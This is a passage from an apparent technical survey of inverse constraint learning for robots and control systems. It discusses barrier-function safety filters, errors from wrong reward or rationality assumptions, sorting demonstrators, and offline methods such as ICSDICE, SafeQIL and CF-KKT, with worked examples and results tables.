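The tube's dependence on dynamics is an advantage if the constraint will protect the same system that supplied the demonstrations. A safety filter leaves the ordinary controller in charge and changes its commands only when they would lead to danger. Many filters use a control barrier function B, which is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. At each moment the filter picks the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies

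dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the region B may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. Since the filter only looks at the present moment, it needs a region that the system is always able to stay inside. The states outside the tube form the largest such region, whereas a region that merely leaves out the wall would let the car drive up to it at full speed.

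*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, by Yang and Sibai, adapts Kim and colleagues' method for this purpose. It assumes a known controller instead of a known reward. This controller completes the task without regard to safety, and the method compares a filtered version of it with the expert. The constraint network then labels new trajectories as safe or unsafe, and the learner trains B on these labels. The table compares the resulting filter with one trained on the true labels.

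| System | Learned labels: collisions | Learned labels: goal reached | True labels: collisions | True labels: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0% | 81% | 0% | 86% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car with limited turning | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels are nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car. For the quadrotor, a small helicopter with six state dimensions, they lead to more than ten times as many collisions as the true labels. Part of the difference comes from a shortcut that Yang and Sibai used to speed up training. Without it, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs and reached its goal in 87.6%. Two earlier methods learn barrier functions from demonstrations without comparing the demonstrations with what the known controller would have done.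 They had much higher collision rates on the quadrotor, 66% and 75%.

For the robot that can stop instantly, the tube and the obstacle are the same, so the constraint network's errors are easy to see. It located the obstacle correctly but also marked the outer parts of the space, where there was no obstacle and no demonstrator had gone. Qadri and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect this combination of the tube and the gaps in the data.

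The results also depend on the cut-off above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems, and recommend choosing one by its performance on validation data. As with the entropy weight in Baert and colleagues' method, only someone who can already count violations can choose the value this way. Yang and Sibai also acknowledge that an expert may depart from the known controller for reasons other than safety, which the learner may mistake for constraints. Their tests left out this risk because the demonstrators were filtered versions of that same controller.

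## When the assumed reward or demonstrator is wrong

The methods described so far all infer that a place is forbidden when demonstrators avoid it even though the known reward would have drawn them there. This inference is valid only if the reward includes everything the demonstrators care about apart from the constraints, and β correctly describes how carefully they pursue that reward.

### A dislike that looks like a ban

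In the three-route example, the learner's assumed reward is −4 for the route through x, −5 for the middle route and −6 for the route through z. Suppose that nothing is forbidden, but the route through x passes a noisy factory, which everyone dislikes as much as a loss of 3 units, so the route's true reward is −7. With β = 1, people take the route through x with probability 0.090, the middle route with probability 0.665 and the route through z with probability 0.245. Ten independent demonstrators all avoid x with probability 0.910¹⁰, or 0.39.

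The learner's model leaves out the factory. Under that model, two thirds of people would go through x, and the chance that all ten would avoid it is 1 in 57,000. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm therefore infers that x is forbidden, and a Bayesian learner that starts with a probability of 0.1 for the ban raises it above 0.999. Both methods infer this nonexistent ban in about two cases out of five.

A learner that considered the dislike as an alternative explanation would be much less sure. Ten people all avoid x with probability 1 under a ban and 0.39 under the dislike, so the demonstrations are only 2.6 times as likely under the ban. The factor of 57,000 compares the ban only with the possibility that nothing puts people off x.

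How much more data would help depends on the strength of the dislike.

| True reward of the route through x | Share of people who take it | Chance that ten people all avoid it | Demonstrations needed for a 95% chance that someone takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.665 | 0.00002 | 3 |
| −7 | 0.090 | 0.39 | 32 |
| −10 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 610 |
| −13 | 0.0002 | 0.998 | 12,200 |

With hard constraints, a single person walking past the factory disproves the ban. A neural network instead learns a score that makes the model's predictions match the observed frequencies. For a dislike of 3 units, x gets a score of e⁻³, or about 0.05, and more demonstrations only make that estimate more precise. The score describes the dislike correctly, but a user could easily mistake it for a safety rule.

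Demonstrations of a different task can be more informative than more demonstrations of the same one. If roadworks lowered the rewards of the other two routes to −12 and −13, 99% of people who merely dislike the factory would go past it, whereas a ban would still keep everyone away. The multi-task method of Kim and colleagues can benefit from this if some of its tasks lower the rewards of the alternatives enough. Another remedy is to learn the reward from the same people in a place where the suspected rule doesn't apply, as Scobee and Sastry did with walks across an empty floor. The learned reward then includes any dislike that people also show there.

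### How a wrong β changes the evidence

A wrong β distorts the evidence even if the reward is otherwise correct. The table shows the factor by which each ban multiplies the probability of the original demonstrations, in which ten people take the middle route. The last column assumes that x is already forbidden.

| Assumed β | Ban on x, the shortest route | Ban on z, the longest route |
|---|---|---|
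| 0.1 | 97 | 629 |
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 115 |
| 1 | 57,000 | 23 |
| 2 | 570 million | 3.6 |

The two columns move in opposite directions. A careful demonstrator would almost always take a better route if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is strong evidence of a ban. The same person would rarely take a worse route even if it were allowed, so its absence is little evidence of one. A learner that assumes too high a β therefore overestimates the probability that better routes are banned and underestimates it for worse routes.

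The first error is more dangerous because people make mistakes. If the true β is 0.1 and nothing is forbidden, ten people will all avoid x by accident about once in a hundred cases. In a task with a hundred separate choices like this, that would happen about once on average, and a learner that assumed β = 1 would assign near-certain probability to a rule that doesn't exist.

In the extreme case, a method treats its demonstrators as optimal. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which infers constraints with a budget, hypothesizes that if the experts were in fact suboptimal, its method would learn alternative constraints under which the demonstrations become optimal.

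Demonstrations do contain some information about β. If two routes are known to be open, the odds of a person choosing one over the other depend only on β and the difference in reward. If that difference is one unit and seven of ten people choose the better route, the estimate of β is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten choose it, the estimate is infinite. This method works only if the assumed reward includes every preference people have between the two routes.

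### Which errors more demonstrations can cure

If the assumed reward leaves out something everyone minds, like the factory, more data can correct the resulting error only if the dislike is weak enough for someone to act against it. Preferences and habits that vary from person to person are easier to deal with, because recording more people helps. If half the population minds the factory, the probability that ten different people all avoid x is below 0.01. For ten trips by one person who minds it, the probability is 0.39, as before.

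The difference is even larger when a demonstrator doesn't know about the better route through x. Such a person behaves exactly like someone forbidden to use it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person doesn't know the route. Ten trips by one person can then favour a ban by a factor of at most 10, because ignorance alone would explain all ten. One trip by each of ten people favours it by a factor of about 9,200. The standard likelihood treats every trajectory as independent and gives a factor of 57,000 in both cases.

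If the demonstrations come from people under different rules, adding more of them makes the inference worse. If x is off limits to half the demonstrators and open to the rest, then among five people who may use x, at least one does so with probability 0.996, and the learner then infers that x is open to everyone. A neural network trained on a large sample of both groups would give x a score of about 0.25, too strict for one group and too lenient for the other.

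### Demonstrations that break the rule

Under the original likelihood, a demonstration that breaks a proposed constraint has probability zero, so a single violation makes the likelihood of the whole dataset zero, however many other demonstrators obey the constraint.

Suppose x is forbidden, and 99 people obey the rule while one breaks it. The probability of this pattern is on the order of 10⁻⁴⁷ without a ban and zero with a strict ban, so maximum likelihood selects no ban. If the model gave each person a 1% chance of ignoring the rule, the pattern's probability under a ban would be about 0.003, and maximum likelihood would select the ban by a wide margin. Scobee and Sastry leave such a relaxation to future work. They also warn that the algorithm may instead learn a less restrictive set of constraints. For example, if the offender cut across one corner of a forbidden area, the algorithm could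 still forbid the other cells but would treat the corner as permitted.

A neural network's gradual scores allow for some violations. In the three-route example, x would score 0.13 if 20% of demonstrators crossed it and 0.50 if half did. If 80% crossed it, which is more than the model predicts even without a rule, the score would not fall.

Liu, Luo and colleagues tested this on the robots in their benchmark by making the expert policies take random actions during recording, until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained a violation. As this share increased, the learned policies broke the constraint much more often and earned less reward. The GAIL-style method and the binary classifier were especially vulnerable. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust of the four, but did much worse at 80%.

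These results overstate the effect of constraint violations alone, because random actions also make an expert worse at the task. The method's limits may also depend on the implementation. In Hugessen and colleagues' later test on HalfCheetah, the maximum-entropy method kept violations near zero even when 80% of the demonstrated trajectories broke the constraint.

### Sorting demonstrators by the rules they follow

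When demonstrators follow different rules, one remedy is to sort them first. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of trucks and cars, which should keep different distances from the vehicle ahead. Recordings of traffic may not label the vehicles, or may label them wrongly. Their method therefore learns the groups and the constraints together, repeating these steps:

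1. For each type of demonstrator, generate trajectories with the current policy for that type, and train a density model, a network that estimates how often the type visits each state-action pair.
2. Assign each demonstration to the type under which its steps have the highest combined probability.
3. For each type, update a separate feasibility function, using only the demonstrations assigned to it and a gradient like Anwar and colleagues'.
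4. Train each type's policy under its own constraint, with a bonus for behaving differently from the other types.

The second step evaluates whole trajectories because trucks and cars behave alike most of the time. If each step is 10% more probable under one type than under another, a 100-step trajectory is nearly 14,000 times as probable under that type. But this calculation treats the steps as independent, so its result can be more certain than the data justify.

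In four 7-by-7 grid worlds with two or three types of agent, methods that did not sort the demonstrations recovered only one constraint. Qiao and colleagues' method recovered the different constraints, and its routes closely resembled the experts'. They then tested four simulated robots, each with two types of demonstrator, one that had to stay out of an area on the left and one that had to stay out of an area on the right. The table gives the share of test runs with a violation for each type, averaged over three seeds.

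| Robot | One constraint for everyone | Sorting by single steps | Sorting by whole trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% / 50% | 25% / 93% | 0% / 0% |
| Ant | 0% / 67% | 34% / 37% | 0% / 0% |
| Swimming robot | 79% / 100% | 73% / 100% | 55% / 28% |
| Walking robot | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 31% / 25% |

Sorting clearly helps, although the swimming and walking robots still break the rules in many runs. The demonstrators were also easy to tell apart because the two types moved in opposite directions. In a harder, preliminary highway test, one type kept at least 20 metres from other cars and the other at least 40. The learned policies kept all distances above 20 metres for the first type and most above 40 for the second.

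Qiao and colleagues also gave 20% of the demonstrations the wrong label in the first round to test whether the method could recover from early mistakes. This had little effect on final performance. The method can correct such labels in the next round, so the test doesn't show what happens when the density model keeps making the same mistake.

The more serious limitation is that the method assumes all types have the same reward. If some people mind the factory and others don't, it can explain the difference only through constraints, so it would tend to infer that the first group is forbidden to pass through x.

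### Different preferences, shared rules

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* makes the opposite assumption, that all demonstrators share the same hard constraints but can have different preferences. Its method, MOCI, models the reward for demonstrators of type k as a weighted sum of features such as grass, rock and water, and learns the weights w_k. The demonstrations aren't labelled by type, so MOCI uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between guessing each demonstration's type and refitting the model.

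It first calculates the probability that demonstration i came from type k:

γᵢₖ = πₖ P(ξᵢ | C, wₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ P(ξᵢ | C, wⱼ)

Here πₖ is the estimated share of demonstrations from type k. With two equally common types, a path with probability 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second belongs to the first with probability 0.8. MOCI then updates the shares and adjusts each type's weights by maximum-entropy IRL, with each demonstration counting in proportion to γᵢₖ. Finally, it runs the usual greedy search for shared constraints, scoring each unvisited state by the likelihood of the whole mixture. Because the search considers only unvisited states, a single violation of a true constraint still prevents MOCI from finding it.

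The test used simulated demonstrators on small grids where water was forbidden. Ten paths came from an agent that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. MOCI correctly identified the water tiles as forbidden and recovered each agent's main preference, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for McPherson and colleagues' greedy method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural one. If every cell counts as either forbidden or permitted, MOCI got fewer than one of the 25 cells wrong on average, the greedy method about six and the neural method nine. MOCI took more than twice as long as the greedy method but about a thirteenth as long as the neural one.

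Modelling different preferences seems to account for less than half of this advantage over the older methods, though the paper attributes the advantage to it. In the paper's ablation, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 random draws with one type for all the demonstrators and 0.0233 with two, with standard deviations above 0.03. The second type raised the average log-likelihood by 0.033 per trajectory, which makes a set of 20 demonstrations about twice as likely. The rest of the advantage may come from MOCI learning a reward, while the other two methods rely on a fixed one. The paper doesn't specify which reward it gave them, and no single reward would have been right for two kinds of demonstrator.

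The false-positive results also offer limited reassurance. Of four thresholds between 0.01 and 2, the highest gave the fewest false constraints. But with a single type, a threshold of 2 accepts a state as a constraint only if it lies on more than 86% of the remaining paths, so the learner would miss most real constraints too. The paper also notes that the user must choose the number of types in advance and that the method cannot represent a rule that people sometimes break.

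### When the reward can explain everything

Learning the reward along with the constraints removes one source of error but introduces another, because the learner can attribute the same behavior to both. In the MOCI experiment, the learner gave water a negative weight for both types of demonstrator and also forbade the water tiles. If it had refined the weights further before looking for constraints, a sufficiently negative weight would have explained almost all of the demonstrators' avoidance of water without a ban.

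The same happens in the three-route example if the learner can choose any penalty for x. A large penalty predicts the demonstrations as well as a ban does, so the likelihood cannot distinguish them. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* concludes that someone has to specify which combinations of reward and constraint to prefer.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes two ways of doing so. Liu and Zhu assume that rewards and constraints are both weighted sums of known features, which lets them prove that each reward has a unique constraint, though that constraint may not be the right one. Jang and others (2023) learn a total reward that explains the behaviour and, in the same optimisation, split it into two parts. They attribute as much of it as they can to the task, using hand-chosen features, and treat the rest as the constraint. A dislike of the factory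 therefore counts as part of the task if noise is one of those features, and as a constraint otherwise.

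## The cost of training, and learning from fixed data

Inferring constraints already takes a lot of computation, and sorting the demonstrators first or learning their reward along with the constraints adds more. In the neural methods, the forward step takes most of the computation because the learner has to retrain the policy whenever the constraint has changed enough.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) lists the settings used in the original implementations of two neural methods. The table shows how much training some of these settings involve.

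| Method and setting | Environment steps per forward step | Rounds | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, shortest | 50,000 | 10 | 0.5 million |
| Maximum entropy, for Ant | 200,000 | 20 | 4 million |
| Maximum entropy, longest | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| Variational, shortest | 6,000 | 150 | 0.9 million |
| Variational, longest | 200,000 | 100 | 20 million |

Anwar and colleagues' demonstrations for Ant contained 22,500 steps in total, and the agent took about 180 practice steps for every step the expert had shown it. A physical robot taking 20 actions a second would have to run continuously for 56 hours to practise that much. Tuning multiplies the number of training steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros ran the variational method for 3 million steps per run and tried eight values of its regulariser on each task, which comes to 24 million steps per task even with a single random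 seed.

The practice is also dangerous. The first policy has no constraint, and the learner can infer one only by comparing the expert's behaviour with that of a policy that does what is forbidden. This does no harm in a simulator, but the simulator must be realistic enough for the agent to discover that breaking the rule earns more reward. Without a simulator, a real machine has to break the rule many times before the learner can infer it.

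### Exploring where the uncertainty matters

Many of the earlier methods assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator that it can set to any state. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agent must travel to a state from the starting point to learn what happens there, so it matters where the agent goes. The 2024 preprint of the same title sets out the theory.

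The learner does not look for a single cost function. It looks for the set of all feasible ones, meaning those under which the expert's policy is optimal and which penalise no more state-action pairs than necessary. Every member of the set has the form

c(s, a) = κ(s, a) A(s, a) + V_c(s) − γE[V_c(s′)]

Here A(s, a) is the reward advantage, the extra reward from taking action a once and then following the expert. The nonnegative multiplier κ sets how heavily the cost function penalizes that extra reward. V_c(s) is the expert's expected total future cost from state s, and E is the average over the next state s′. With a hard constraint the expert incurs no cost, so V_c is zero and only the first term remains.

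In the two-bridge example, suppose the choice of route is a single action. The lower bridge saves four steps, so its advantage is 4, and any positive cost for it is feasible. The 14-step route has an advantage of −4, so its cost is zero.

The learner has to estimate the advantages from experience, and mistakes change the set. If a few unusual trips suggest that the 14-step route takes only nine steps, the expert appears to have given up reward there too, and the estimated set includes costs on a permitted route. If the lower bridge appears to take 11 steps, the real constraint disappears. For each feasible cost function c, the estimated set contains some ĉ that satisfies

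|c − ĉ| ≤ γ|(P − P̂)V_c| + κ|A − Â|

where P stands for the transition probabilities and a hat marks an estimate. The first term is the error in predicting future costs. The second is the error in the advantage, which comes from misjudging either the dynamics or the expert's policy. Errors of both kinds grow with the length of the task. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the predicted value of the next state can produce an error of about 2 in the advantage. The multiplier κ can be as large as the highest possible cost divided by the smallest non-zero advantage, so the bound is loosest when the expert has given up very little reward.

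Yue and colleagues require every feasible cost function to have an estimated one close to it, and every estimated cost function to be close to a feasible one. Without the second requirement, a learner could succeed by returning a very large set of cost functions.

Their two exploration strategies both use a confidence width for each state-action pair,

C(s, a) = min{σ√(ℓ / 2N), C_max}

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the pair, ℓ is a logarithmic factor, C_max is the highest possible cost and σ is a constant that depends on the task. Ignoring ℓ, four times as many tries halve the width. The first strategy, BEAR, temporarily replaces the task's reward with C and trains a policy to collect as much of it as possible. This sends the agent to the places it knows least about. It then updates its counts and repeats, until the largest width divided by 1 − γ is below the target accuracy.

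BEAR spends effort on places that no sensible policy would visit. For example, it would thoroughly explore a large empty field behind the starting point, although nobody crosses it to reach the goal. The second strategy, PCSE, considers only policies that could still turn out to be optimal, meaning those whose estimated reward is close to the best and whose estimated cost is at most slightly over budget. Both conditions tighten as the estimates improve, but early on they exclude almost nothing, so the agent may still enter forbidden states often.

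The numbers of samples that suffice, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are:

| Strategy | Upper bound on samples |
|---|---|
| BEAR | σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²) |
| PCSE | the smaller of BEAR's bound and σ²(6ε′ + b)²SA / (Δ²ε²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the accuracy when the algorithm stops, ε′ is the accuracy one round earlier, and b is the constraint's budget. Δ is the smallest cost advantage, the extra cost of an action compared with the optimal policy. (It must mean the smallest non-zero one, because a deterministic policy's own actions have an advantage of zero.) The constant is

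σ = γC_max(R_max(3 + γ)/A_min + 1 − γ) / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward for a step and A_min is the smallest non-zero reward advantage. BEAR's bound uses √2 × C_max instead if that is larger.

These bounds show how the need for data grows, but they do not predict how much data a real task needs. One example is a grid of 81 cells with eight moves, rewards and costs of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a smallest advantage of 0.1. By BEAR's formula, estimating total costs to within a tenth of their maximum takes about 800 billion samples. Because σ itself contains 1/(1 − γ)², raising γ to 0.99 with the same ε makes the bound about a million times larger.

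In practice, far fewer samples are enough. Yue and colleagues compared BEAR and PCSE with four standard exploration strategies, including random and maximum-entropy exploration, in four grid worlds where 5% of actions were random. All six eventually performed similarly, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. In two of the grids, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the best route. PCSE also worked in a maze with continuous positions, which the theory does not cover.

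The gain in efficiency depends on an expert who is always available. The agent observes what the expert would do in every state the agent visits. These include states the expert would never have entered unprompted, so fixed recordings cannot supply the same information.

### Reweighting existing recordings

If new exploration is too dangerous or expensive, the learner can look for the contrast in existing data. ICSDICE, the method in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Liu and others, 2024), does this with two fixed datasets, one from experts who obey the constraint and one from other policies that may break it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) call ICSDICE the primary earlier offline method and use it as their main baseline in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*.

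Distribution correction estimation, the technique in the name, predicts how a policy would perform without running it. It gives each recorded state-action pair a weight

w(s, a) = ρ(s, a) / d(s, a)

where d is the pair's frequency in the data and ρ is the frequency with which the policy would visit it. The policy's average reward is then the average of w × R over the recordings. The weights must be consistent with the dynamics, because an agent cannot leave a place more often than it arrives there.

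Zhang and colleagues describe ICSDICE as constructing distributions that break the constraint and earn more reward than the expert, and using them to identify the unsafe region. In the three-route example, the experts always take the middle route and earn −5. Suppose the second dataset contains trips along all three routes.

| Route | Reward | Share of recordings | Weight | Share after reweighting |
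|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through x | −4 | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Middle | −5 | 50% | 0.4 | 20% |
| Through z | −6 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

The recordings have an average reward of −5.1, slightly below the experts' average. Reweighting raises the recordings' average to −4.2. If the experts are optimal, no safe behaviour can achieve an average that high. The only part of the reweighted behaviour that the experts never show is the route through x.

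This reasoning requires data that record violations from before learning began. If nobody in the second dataset had gone through x, no choice of weights could have raised the average above −5. The same is true for any hard constraint and optimal expert, because a mixture of permitted steps is itself permitted and so cannot beat the expert. The robot benchmark that Quan and others used has 50,000 expert steps and 200,000 steps from other policies for each task, and by Zhang and colleagues' count, between 23% and 74% of those other steps break the constraint. A simulator can easily supply such data, but a hospital or an airline would not want to break constraints to collect it.

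Zhang and colleagues also tested ICSDICE when the only unknown was the position of a boundary, whose true value was −3. ICSDICE placed it at −1.23 for HalfCheetah, forbidding too much, and at −3.99 for Ant, forbidding too little. Zhang and colleagues developed a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully than ICSDICE.

### Putting caution into the values of actions

Papadopoulos and Vouros keep the live environment but remove the nested loop. Their method, SafeQIL, never infers a constraint set. It trains a policy by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. SafeQIL makes these estimates pessimistic in states that the demonstrators did not visit.

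A discriminator network estimates the probability g(s) that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The reward for a step is then, in effect,

g(s) R(s, a) + (1 − g(s)) ln g(s)

In a familiar state, g is close to 1 and the agent gets the task's ordinary reward. If g is 0.01, a step that would ordinarily earn 1 unit earns about −4.5. An agent that has strayed can still earn more by returning to familiar states. In Anwar and colleagues' method, however, the scores are multiplied, so one bad step is enough to rule out the whole trajectory.

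A second mechanism limits the value of any action in an unfamiliar state. The algorithm finds a similar demonstrated state and calculates the value of what the demonstrator did there. If the action in the unfamiliar state has a higher value, training lowers it. (Papadopoulos and Vouros write that they choose the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, but the method only makes sense with the highest.) When the researchers removed this limit in one task, average violations changed little, but violations varied much more between runs.

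SafeQIL returns a policy but no constraint that people could inspect or use for another robot. It is also not an offline method, because in addition to demonstrations it needs a million steps in the environment, during which the agent can break the rules. A million steps is a third of what the variational method used in the same comparison, but twice as many as the shortest maximum-entropy setting.

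A person produced the demonstrations by steering simulated robots with a keyboard, which is unusual in this literature. Each of four tasks had 40 demonstrations, and none contained a violation. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average safety cost. The maximum-entropy column uses the better of Anwar and colleagues' own settings.

| Task | Human | No constraint | Maximum entropy | Variational | GAIL-style | SafeQIL |
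|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 23.2 / 63 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 28.4 / 178 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | 0.3 / 222 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push a box with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | 0.0 / 203 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | −0.6 / 57 |

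On every task, SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than the maximum-entropy method, and its cost was 30% to 92% lower than that of an agent that ignored the constraint. But no method came close to the human, who earned a good reward without any violations. On the two car tasks, SafeQIL's average reward was below zero, so its cost was lower partly because it acted cautiously and failed to do the task. On the circle task, the variational method earned about the same reward as SafeQIL with a fifth of the safety cost. With three seeds per method, some averages are very uncertain. For example, SafeQIL's average cost of 70 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

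Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned all the methods to improve the balance between reward and safety cost, which a real user could not measure.

Surprisingly, most methods got worse when the researchers repeated two of the tasks with more demonstrations (80, 160 and 320). SafeQIL's cost on the box task was 57 with 40 demonstrations, 58 with 80, 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. The researchers suggest that the demonstrator's habits changed between recording sessions, so the larger datasets show different actions in nearly identical situations. The human's average reward on that task also rose steadily, from 7.5 in the smallest dataset to 9.0 in the largest, which is consistent with improvement through practice. A likelihood that treats all demonstrations as independent samples from one fixed policy cannot represent such improvement.

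### Trying the forbidden behaviour in a learned model

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to obtain the contrast without any recorded violations. Their method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations and lets the forbidden behaviour happen only inside that model. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
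2. Take a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration and make 64 copies of its actions, adding random noise to each.
3. Run the original actions and the noisy copies through the model from the same starting state.
4. Keep each copy that earns more than the original, and treat it as infeasible.
5. Train a constraint network to give high values to the kept copies and low values to the demonstrations.

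The 2018 method by Chou, Berenson and Ozay uses the same reasoning, but it needs known dynamics to find higher-reward alternatives. Chou is also a co-author of the new paper.

Comparing only 24 steps would be unfair, since an agent can gain in the short run by getting into a bad position. CF-KKT therefore adds an estimate of what the final state is worth:

J = Σₕ γʰR(sₕ, aₕ) + γᴴV(s_H)

where H is 24 and h runs from 0 to 23. A lemma gives the conditions under which the comparison is valid. Suppose that the demonstration is globally optimal among the feasible trajectories, the dynamics are exact, and V is the most reward that any feasible continuation can earn, or minus infinity if none exists. Then any alternative with a higher J must violate the constraint somewhere in its 24 steps. The proof is by contradiction. If the alternative were safe throughout, one could follow it and then continue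 in the best feasible way. The result would be a feasible trajectory that earns more than the demonstration, which is impossible if the demonstration is optimal.

None of the three conditions holds in practice, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the demonstrations as locally optimal, meaning only that small changes would not improve them. For example, if a person always walks around the left side of a pond when the right side is shorter, their path is locally optimal. If a noisy copy of that path went around the right side, the method would mark the right side as forbidden.

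The estimate of V also has a large influence. In the experiments γ is 0.99, so a robot that earned the same reward at every step would get about 79% of J from V and 21% from the 24 simulated steps. Zhang and colleagues fit V to the experts' returns, so it is least reliable in the unfamiliar states where noisy copies tend to end up. The dynamics model is also least reliable there. In the robot tests, the noise was so large compared with the permitted range that at least 60% of the disturbed action values hit a limit, which takes the simulated robot far from anything in the demonstrations.

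The lemma also guarantees only that at least one of the 24 steps is a violation. The training loss raises the average constraint value over all 24, so it can raise the value of permitted steps that led up to a violation.

### What the demonstrations reveal about the boundary

The other half of CF-KKT uses only the demonstrations. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe any well-behaved optimum under constraints. If a small change to an optimal trajectory would raise the reward, a constraint must block that change, and it can do so only where the trajectory touches its boundary. Training penalizes the constraint network when the constraint's slope does not balance the reward's slope along a demonstration, when the network marks a demonstrated step as forbidden, and when it places all the demonstrated steps far inside the permitted region.

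Strictly, these conditions link every step of a trajectory to the next. When Zhang and colleagues imposed them in full, training broke down numerically on two robots and the reward collapsed on the others, so they apply the conditions to each step separately, which loses some information.

If the form of the constraint is known and only a number is missing, an optimisation solver can apply the full conditions. From one demonstration, it placed HalfCheetah's boundary at −2.98 instead of −3, but Ant's at −2.05. For a bound of this kind, the conditions require that no demonstrated position lies beyond the boundary and that at least one lies on it if the constraint has any influence. The estimate must therefore be the furthest position the demonstrator reached, so its accuracy depends on how close the demonstrator came to the true boundary.

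The KKT terms and the noisy copies correct opposite errors. Without the KKT terms, the network rejected every step in the robots' second dataset, including the permitted ones. Without the noisy copies, it ranked permitted and forbidden states little better than chance on four of the five robots, and usually allowed too much.

### Results of CF-KKT

Zhang and colleagues first used four simulated mazes with differently shaped forbidden regions. They measured overlap as the area shared by the true and inferred regions divided by their combined area, counting the shared part once. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE averaged 0.425. For two regions of equal size, these scores mean that they share about 83% and 60% of their area. CF-KKT scored higher in all four mazes, although ICSDICE had 7,000 extra recorded steps that could include violations. The scores compare only the shape and position of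 the inferred regions, because the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden for every method.

They then tested five simulated robots, with ten seeds each. The table shows the average number of steps per 1,000-step episode that broke the constraint.

| Robot | State dimensions | Forbidden | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 27 | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
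| Ant, restricted joints | 27 | Summed speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper | 11 | Foot angle beyond 0.3 either way | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 18 | Position below −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker, speed limit | 17 | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT had fewer violations on all five robots. It also earned more reward on the hopper and the Ant with restricted joints, but less on the other three. On the speed-limited Ant, for example, average reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. That loss is small compared with the 97% drop in violations, and some loss is expected because the reward increases with speed, which the constraint limits.

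The learned constraints are less impressive than the policies. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the network gives a forbidden state a higher value than a permitted one on held-out data. Guessing would score 0.5. CF-KKT scored 0.99 on HalfCheetah but only 0.62 on the Ant with restricted joints and 0.60 on the hopper. Yet it cut violations on the hopper by more than 80%.

To check the central assumption, the researchers measured how many of the kept copies really contained a violation, and found that between 92% and 100% did. This is reassuring, but they do not report the share for the rejected copies. With noise this strong, an Ant's joints might exceed a speed limit whether or not the copy earned more reward, in which case comparing rewards would do little to identify violations.

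"Without unsafe data" also applies only to inferring the constraint. Zhang and colleagues trained the final robot policies on the second dataset, which includes violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rejected. They did this to keep the comparison with ICSDICE fair. A user with only safe demonstrations would have to train the policy another way, and the robot tests do not show how well that would work.

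The paper lists four limitations: the weights of the loss terms depend on the environment, the reward must be known and differentiable, the step-by-step conditions ignore links across time, and the quality of the noisy copies depends on the dynamics model away from the demonstrations. Replacing the known reward with a network trained to predict it raised violations on the Ant with restricted joints from 15 to 89 per episode. Training the network to match the gradients of the true reward reduced violations to 67, but this requires already knowing the true reward.

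However, a run of 20,000 training steps takes only five to ten minutes on a single graphics processor, and inferring the constraint requires no environment steps beyond the demonstrations.

### How large and realistic the tests have been

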